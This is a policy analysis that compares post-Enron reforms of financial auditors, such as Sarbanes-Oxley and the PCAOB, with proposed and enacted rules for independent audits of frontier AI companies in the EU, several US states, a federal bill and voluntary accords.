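An AI evaluator that ignored the international network's guidance, or filled in the AEF-1 checklist carelessly, would risk little beyond its reputation. Nobody licenses AI evaluators, inspects their work or can bar a bad one from working. Before 2002, the accounting firms that audited American listed companies needed a state license but otherwise mostly inspected each other. The collapse of the energy company Enron ended that arrangement.

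### What Congress changed after Enron

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let it keep off its books. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, one noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron.

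The profession's own checks did not catch this. Every three years another accounting firm reviewed each large firm's quality controls, and in more than 20 years no large firm had failed. Deloitte's review of Andersen, which Andersen published a month after Enron's bankruptcy, was also favorable. By then Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies long before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

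In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set new rules for the auditors of listed companies:

- Other services: An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, do its internal auditing or act as its manager or lawyer. It may still give tax advice if the client's directors approve.
- Rotation: The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over after five years.
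- Cooling-off: A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
- Hiring: A committee of independent directors, not the managers, chooses, pays and supervises the auditor.
- Inspection: A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), checks the auditors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation whose members are appointed, and whose rules are approved, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so an audit firm cannot cut its budget. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine,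 and it publishes the failures they find. It can fine a firm or withdraw its registration. However, it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

An SEC independence rule also bans most joint business between an auditor and its client. In the 1990s Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while helping to sell and install PeopleSoft's products. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm for six months from taking on new listed audit clients. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks much like Ernst & Young's arrangement with PeopleSoft, and no AI rule now in force prohibits it.

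### Whether audits got better

The evidence is best for inspection. Some countries, including China, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, although companies audited there could list their shares in the United States. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors it could not inspect. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in companies' earnings once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

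The case for the ban on other services is weaker. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their accounts before 2002 with similar companies that did not. They found no clear link between corrections and what a company paid its auditor for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, two of the services Congress banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections. The study could not measure whether the ban increased public trust in audits, which was one of the ban's purposes.

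Rotating audit partners seems to help a little or not at all. Clive Lennox and two colleagues found that auditors in China demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. But Gipper, Leuz and Luzi Hail, using the PCAOB's own data on American audits, found little sign that quality fell while a partner stayed or rose when a new one took over.

Many audits are still poor. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and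 give its work to the SEC, but the plan did not become law.

This record suggests that a body that rechecks AI evaluators' work would do more good than a long list of rules about who may be an evaluator. The Gujarat trial also supports rechecking, since unannounced rechecks were among the changes that together cut false reports. But the body would need the legal power to see the evidence, and nobody has that power over AI evaluators.

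### An auditor of auditors for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that policymakers set up such a body, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would write its own standards and could move at the speed of the private sector, while final government approval would give the standards legitimacy. It could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialties. A small group might qualify to test models for biological dangers, but leading the audit of a whole company might require a larger one. Specialists could join the larger audits as subcontractors or consortium members.

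Three further proposals would limit the company's influence over its auditor. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from offering work to whichever evaluator accepts the weakest publication rights. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving from the auditor to the company and from the company to the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year period is narrower, since it covers only an auditor who becomes one of the client's top officers.

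Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings list the assumptions behind them and expire automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a conclusion about a company's monitoring would lapse when the company replaced the monitoring system. Financial audits have no equivalent, because last year's accounts do not change.

Some of this could start without a law. AI companies, donors, investors and insurers could pay someone to assess the quality of audits and publish the results. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited frontier AI, particularly for health and defense. Insurers could give companies a reason to seek audits if governments clarified which AI risks ordinary policies cover.

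Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and they would be among the first to seek accreditation. They know the work, but they also have an interest in how hard the accreditation test is. Letting them set it alone would be a mistake, since accountants reviewed each other for decades without failing a large firm.

### What could go wrong

There may be too few people qualified to inspect AI evaluators, because inspectors need the same skills as evaluators and AI companies pay people with those skills very well. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, more than five times what METR raised in its largest fundraising effort. A body that supervised a dozen AI evaluators could be far smaller, but it might still hire several of the best people away from the evaluators it was supposed to improve.

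Audits can also become a formality. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and the employer does not have to reach any particular score. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tool. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

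Accreditation could shut out small evaluators, while large consultancies such as Accenture would find the paperwork much easier. After Sarbanes-Oxley, more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies, according to a 2011 study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox. The firms that left had done worse work on average, and their former clients got stricter auditors, so the losses probably improved auditing. AI evaluation has no evaluators to spare. If the cost of accreditation drove out one of two groups that understand a particular danger, the other would have no competition and nobody to check its work.

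The same scarcity makes auditors hard to punish. Andersen's fall reduced the five large accounting firms to four, and when KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors agreed not to put the firm on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large firm. A regulator with only a few AI evaluators to choose from would be just as reluctant to revoke a license.

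Liability is the hardest of these problems. If an evaluator approves a model that later helps someone cause a disaster, the victims' claims could exceed the evaluator's assets, and insurers may refuse to cover them. Careful evaluators might then leave the work to those with few assets to lose. But an evaluator that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith auditors only if they follow established best practices, so those practices would have to be established first.

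### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The Code commits companies to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for these risks. A company may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. For example, it could hold a public call for 20 working days to show that it had searched. To qualify, evaluators need expertise and good information security, and must promise to protect confidential information. These criteria don't limit payment or other business between the evaluator and the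 company, and the company chooses the evaluator.

The Code is stronger on evaluation after a model's release. Companies have to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including its raw reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate, through legal action or by closing accounts, against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct. Their disclosure policies should not normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. No American law gives evaluators comparable access or protection.

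The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If a company's documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint outside experts, who must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". This is the broadest independence rule now in force because it covers the company's rivals as well as the company itself. The company also has no say in who the experts are. But the Act treats these evaluations as exceptional, so they do not replace a yearly audit, and it does not require the Commission to publish the results.

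### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "use third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same requirement. Neither law sets a test of independence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this approach as a policy commitment that the company writes for itself.

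New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act, which required a yearly independent audit with a published report when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version came in an amendment of 27 March 2026, which brought the law closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that the final version dropped the audit even though California's own expert group had recommended third-party audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York still requires a single audit, but the two legal analyses contradict this. The amendment did give New York's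 banking regulator a new office that can write further rules.

Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. From January 2028 they must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they substantially comply. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result.

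Under this rule, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic in Illinois if Anthropic still holds the Goodfire shares it bought in 2025, but it could audit OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. The rule has no look-back period, so someone who left a company last month and sold their shares could audit it. The rule would probably allow Accenture as an auditor too, unless a court decided that joint business counts as a financial interest.

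Companies must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. Two articles disagree about which version the state receives. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the company sends the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, but according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), it sends them the full report. Officials with only the redacted version could not judge whether the company had removed too much.

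Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, and OpenAI endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, because there is no agreed standard for what makes a company safe enough. But auditors in Illinois would mostly check whether a company kept the promises in its own published framework, which is less subjective, though it gives companies a reason to promise less.

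### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It provides for two different audits. One is a yearly compliance audit for developers that over the past three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Its independence rules are nearly the same as those in Illinois. The auditor would also have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and how it manages conflicts.

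Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which is much harder than judging whether the company followed its own plan. A Commerce Department official would issue the licenses. Each applicant would have to show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", report its sources of funding and audit its own staff for ties to the industry. The department would write the detailed rules later, so nobody knows whether METR's free tokens, or its donors' shares in AI companies, would count against it.

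The verifier would work like this:

1. The company picks a verifier from those with a license and pays it. It must provide people, systems and unredacted records on request. The verifier's report describes any important limit on its access.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
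4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a version with redactions and a reason for them. Federal officials, or state attorneys general who have signed up to receive reports, can ask the department to review a redaction.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

Sending the report to the company and the regulator at the same time would end most of the private negotiation over drafts. The company could still argue for redactions in the public version, but it could not soften the version the regulator reads. None of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed with evaluators gives a regulator simultaneous access to the report.

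The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers and whose staff helped write the Brundage proposal, praised this rule because it leaves verifiers free to improve their methods while holding them to the results. The rule might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, since a long list would protect their licenses. A company could then claim, with some justification, that the serious warnings were lost among the trivial ones.

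The bill would replace most of a verifier's liability with the threat of losing its license. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. These limits would make insurance affordable, but a negligent verifier would have little to fear beyond losing its license.

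Licensing also gives politicians a new kind of influence. Eastland reported for Bloomberg (*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*) that Trump administration officials had been skeptical of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters favor slowing AI development. Under the bill, such officials would decide which evaluators are independent. If they rejected an applicant on ideological grounds, the decision could look exactly like a finding that the applicant's donors were too close to the industry. An outside panel could reduce this danger, but the bill's expert panels only advise.

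OpenAI backs the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would start too late without records made at the time of the events. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep reports and supporting material for at least five years, but that would not help if a company had never recorded the decision in question.

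The bill is far from becoming law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, and Trahan's office said it would bring the Illinois, New York and California safety laws under federal control. Illinois might then have lost its audits before the first one took place. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the text, of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any version will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues thought in *November 2026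 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that states might still move faster than Congress.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The assessment would come from "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not define "independent", and it sets no common auditor or method of testing, as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*.

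*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about 10 people would oversee it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials later agreed on dates with the companies. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and each board committee aims to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

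A board committee is a sensible recipient for the audit results. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after Enron, also relies on a board committee, but has it choose the auditor as well. The accord has its committees oversee the auditors but does not say who hires them. Having the committees hire the auditors would cost the companies nothing and would keep the choice away from the managers whose work is being audited. The accord also does not require anyone to publish the results.

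The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow "some independent testing". The Next Web reported that the promise applies only "where appropriate". The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

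| Rule and its status in December 2026 | Who must be audited | Who may audit | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | Qualified evaluators whom the company picks | The EU's AI Office, and the public if the evaluator publishes |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations (in force) | Models the Commission decides to examine | The Commission, or experts independent of all AI providers | The Commission |
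| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No rule | The public sees the company's own account of outside testing |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | No rule | The public sees the company's own account of outside testing |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | A competent third party, with no financial interest on either side | The public and the state see a redacted report, and the state may see more |
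| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers above the lower thresholds | Much the same as in Illinois | The public sees a redacted report and the Commerce Department a full one |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | Developers above the higher thresholds | A licensee whom the company picks | The Commerce Department and the company see it together, and the public a redacted version |
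| White House Accord (voluntary) | The signatory companies | An "independent" auditor, not defined | The company's board committee |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | Ten companies, for some tests | Not defined | A public directory of results that are not sensitive |

The public directory is the most promising part of the Paris Call. If companies and evaluators listed every result there, including a line for each one they withheld, readers could see how many unfavorable tests went unpublished. The directory's usefulness will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive.
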